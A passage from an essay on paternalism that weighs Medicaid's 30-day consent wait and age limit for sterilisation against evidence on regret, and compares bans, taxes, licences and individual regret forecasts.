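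The rule is not the only obstacle. *Contraception Use in Patients With Unfulfilled Permanent Postpartum Contraception Requests* reports that 30 to 50% of all patients who want the operation after giving birth leave hospital without it, sometimes because no operating room is free or for medical reasons. *Association between neighborhood disadvantage and fulfillment of desired postpartum sterilization* cites an earlier study by the same researchers, which found no significant difference between Medicaid and private patients after adjusting for other characteristics of patients and doctors. The researchers suggest that differences in prenatal care explain part of the gap before adjustment. But a woman who first sees a doctor late in pregnancy may be unable to sign the form 30 days before the birth, so adjusting for prenatal care could hide some of the rule's effect.

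None of these figures measures how much regret the wait prevents. According to a clinician whom Young quotes, some patients signed the form without knowing about the wait, or thought it was a deadline for having the operation, so they can't have used it to reflect.

*Assessing the Barriers to Postpartum Tubal Ligation Among Multiparous Women* offers some support for delay. Of 715 mothers who did not have the operation, 568 said they had changed their minds after giving birth, and 213 wanted more children. But the women could give several reasons, and 589 said they had not received enough information. Some may also have made the best of not getting what they had wanted, as people often do.

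If consent problems caused two-thirds of the 56% of requests that went unfulfilled, they stopped about 37% of the women. If the wait in the invented example stopped 37% of the women who would have been content with the operation, it would also have to stop about 87% of those who would have regretted it to prevent as much harm as it caused. The actual harm may be smaller, because some women have the operation later or use another reliable method.

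### Age limits and bans

Medicaid also won't pay to sterilise anyone under 21. An age limit works like a long delay. A woman who has to wait several years may meet a new partner or find that she wants a child, but she also goes without the operation for longer. Either change is unlikely in a 30-day wait. Society has more authority over children, as even Mill accepted, so limits for them are easier to defend than limits for adults.

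Rizzo and Whitman object that uniform rules restrict people who are not making a mistake and miss others who are. A ban on sterilisation before 31 would turn away about four women for every one who would have expressed regret. It would also turn away young women who had never given birth, although they expressed the least regret in the Collaborative Review. Mothers of babies expressed much more, so a waiting period after childbirth may target likely regret better than a limit based on age alone, provided women can get the operation afterwards.

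Prohibition is easier to justify when most people would regret the choice. If 70% of people who took up smoking came to regret it, a ban would help on average even if smoking harmed each of them only half as much as it benefited each of the others. Conly thinks it's a good bet that most smokers wish they didn't smoke, so this argument may support banning cigarettes even though it doesn't support banning sterilisation. But it ignores the difficulty of enforcing a ban. Mill noted that nearly half of the American states had banned alcohol, and that several had repealed the law because they couldn't enforce it.

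O'Donoghue and Rabin think bans are rarely the best policy, because taxes let people who value something highly keep buying it. They also suggest a high tax that people could avoid by buying a cheap licence in advance. Someone who wants to eat chips next month would buy the licence. Someone who would rather not eat them would go without it, whether or not she foresees being tempted, and would face the tax if she gave in. People would make this choice in advance, when present bias doesn't distort their wishes, though projection bias could lead someone to buy the licence during a craving.

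### Forecasts about one person

A model that accurately predicted each applicant's chance of regretting an operation would avoid some of the mistakes of a uniform rule, and could justify either more freedom or less. Suppose 20% of applicants would regret the operation, and the model correctly gives one in ten applicants an 80% chance of regret and the others about 13%. If the loss from an operation someone regrets is twice the gain from one they don't, refusal helps when the chance of regret is above one third. A rule based on the average would refuse nobody, while a rule based on the model would refuse the one in ten at high risk. If the loss is five times the gain, the threshold is one sixth. A rule based on the average would then refuse everyone, while a rule based on the model would let nine in ten go ahead.

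Such a forecast means only that 80% of people with similar records came to regret the operation, and the woman may differ from them in ways that the records leave out. Rizzo and Whitman (2021), in *The unsolved Hayekian knowledge problem in behavioral economics*, argue that researchers learn, at best, about particular types of people in particular circumstances. A model can describe a narrower type of person, but this helps only if its percentages are accurate. In studies, models have predicted jobs and births with moderate success, but the studies did not test whether models could predict regret.

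For Feinberg, an accurate forecast of regret would not be enough to justify restricting a choice. If a doctor tells a woman that she has an 80% chance of regretting an operation, and she understands this and still wants it, she is no longer making a factual mistake. A more accurate forecast gives the doctor more reason to tell her about it, but once she has taken it into account, a soft paternalist has less reason to refuse her the operation.

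Conly could reply that people often know a risk without applying it to themselves, as most of the marriage licence applicants did with divorce. But the woman may have good reasons to reject the forecast, since people's own predictions can add information missing from official records, as the unemployed Germans' predictions did. A doctor could ask her why she disagrees before deciding whether she has overlooked something or knows something the model leaves out.

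Refusals would also make the model harder to check. If doctors refused every woman with a high predicted chance of regret, they would never find out how many would have been content, and any overestimate of the risk could go uncorrected. To test the model, they would have to operate on some of these women and follow them for ten years or more.
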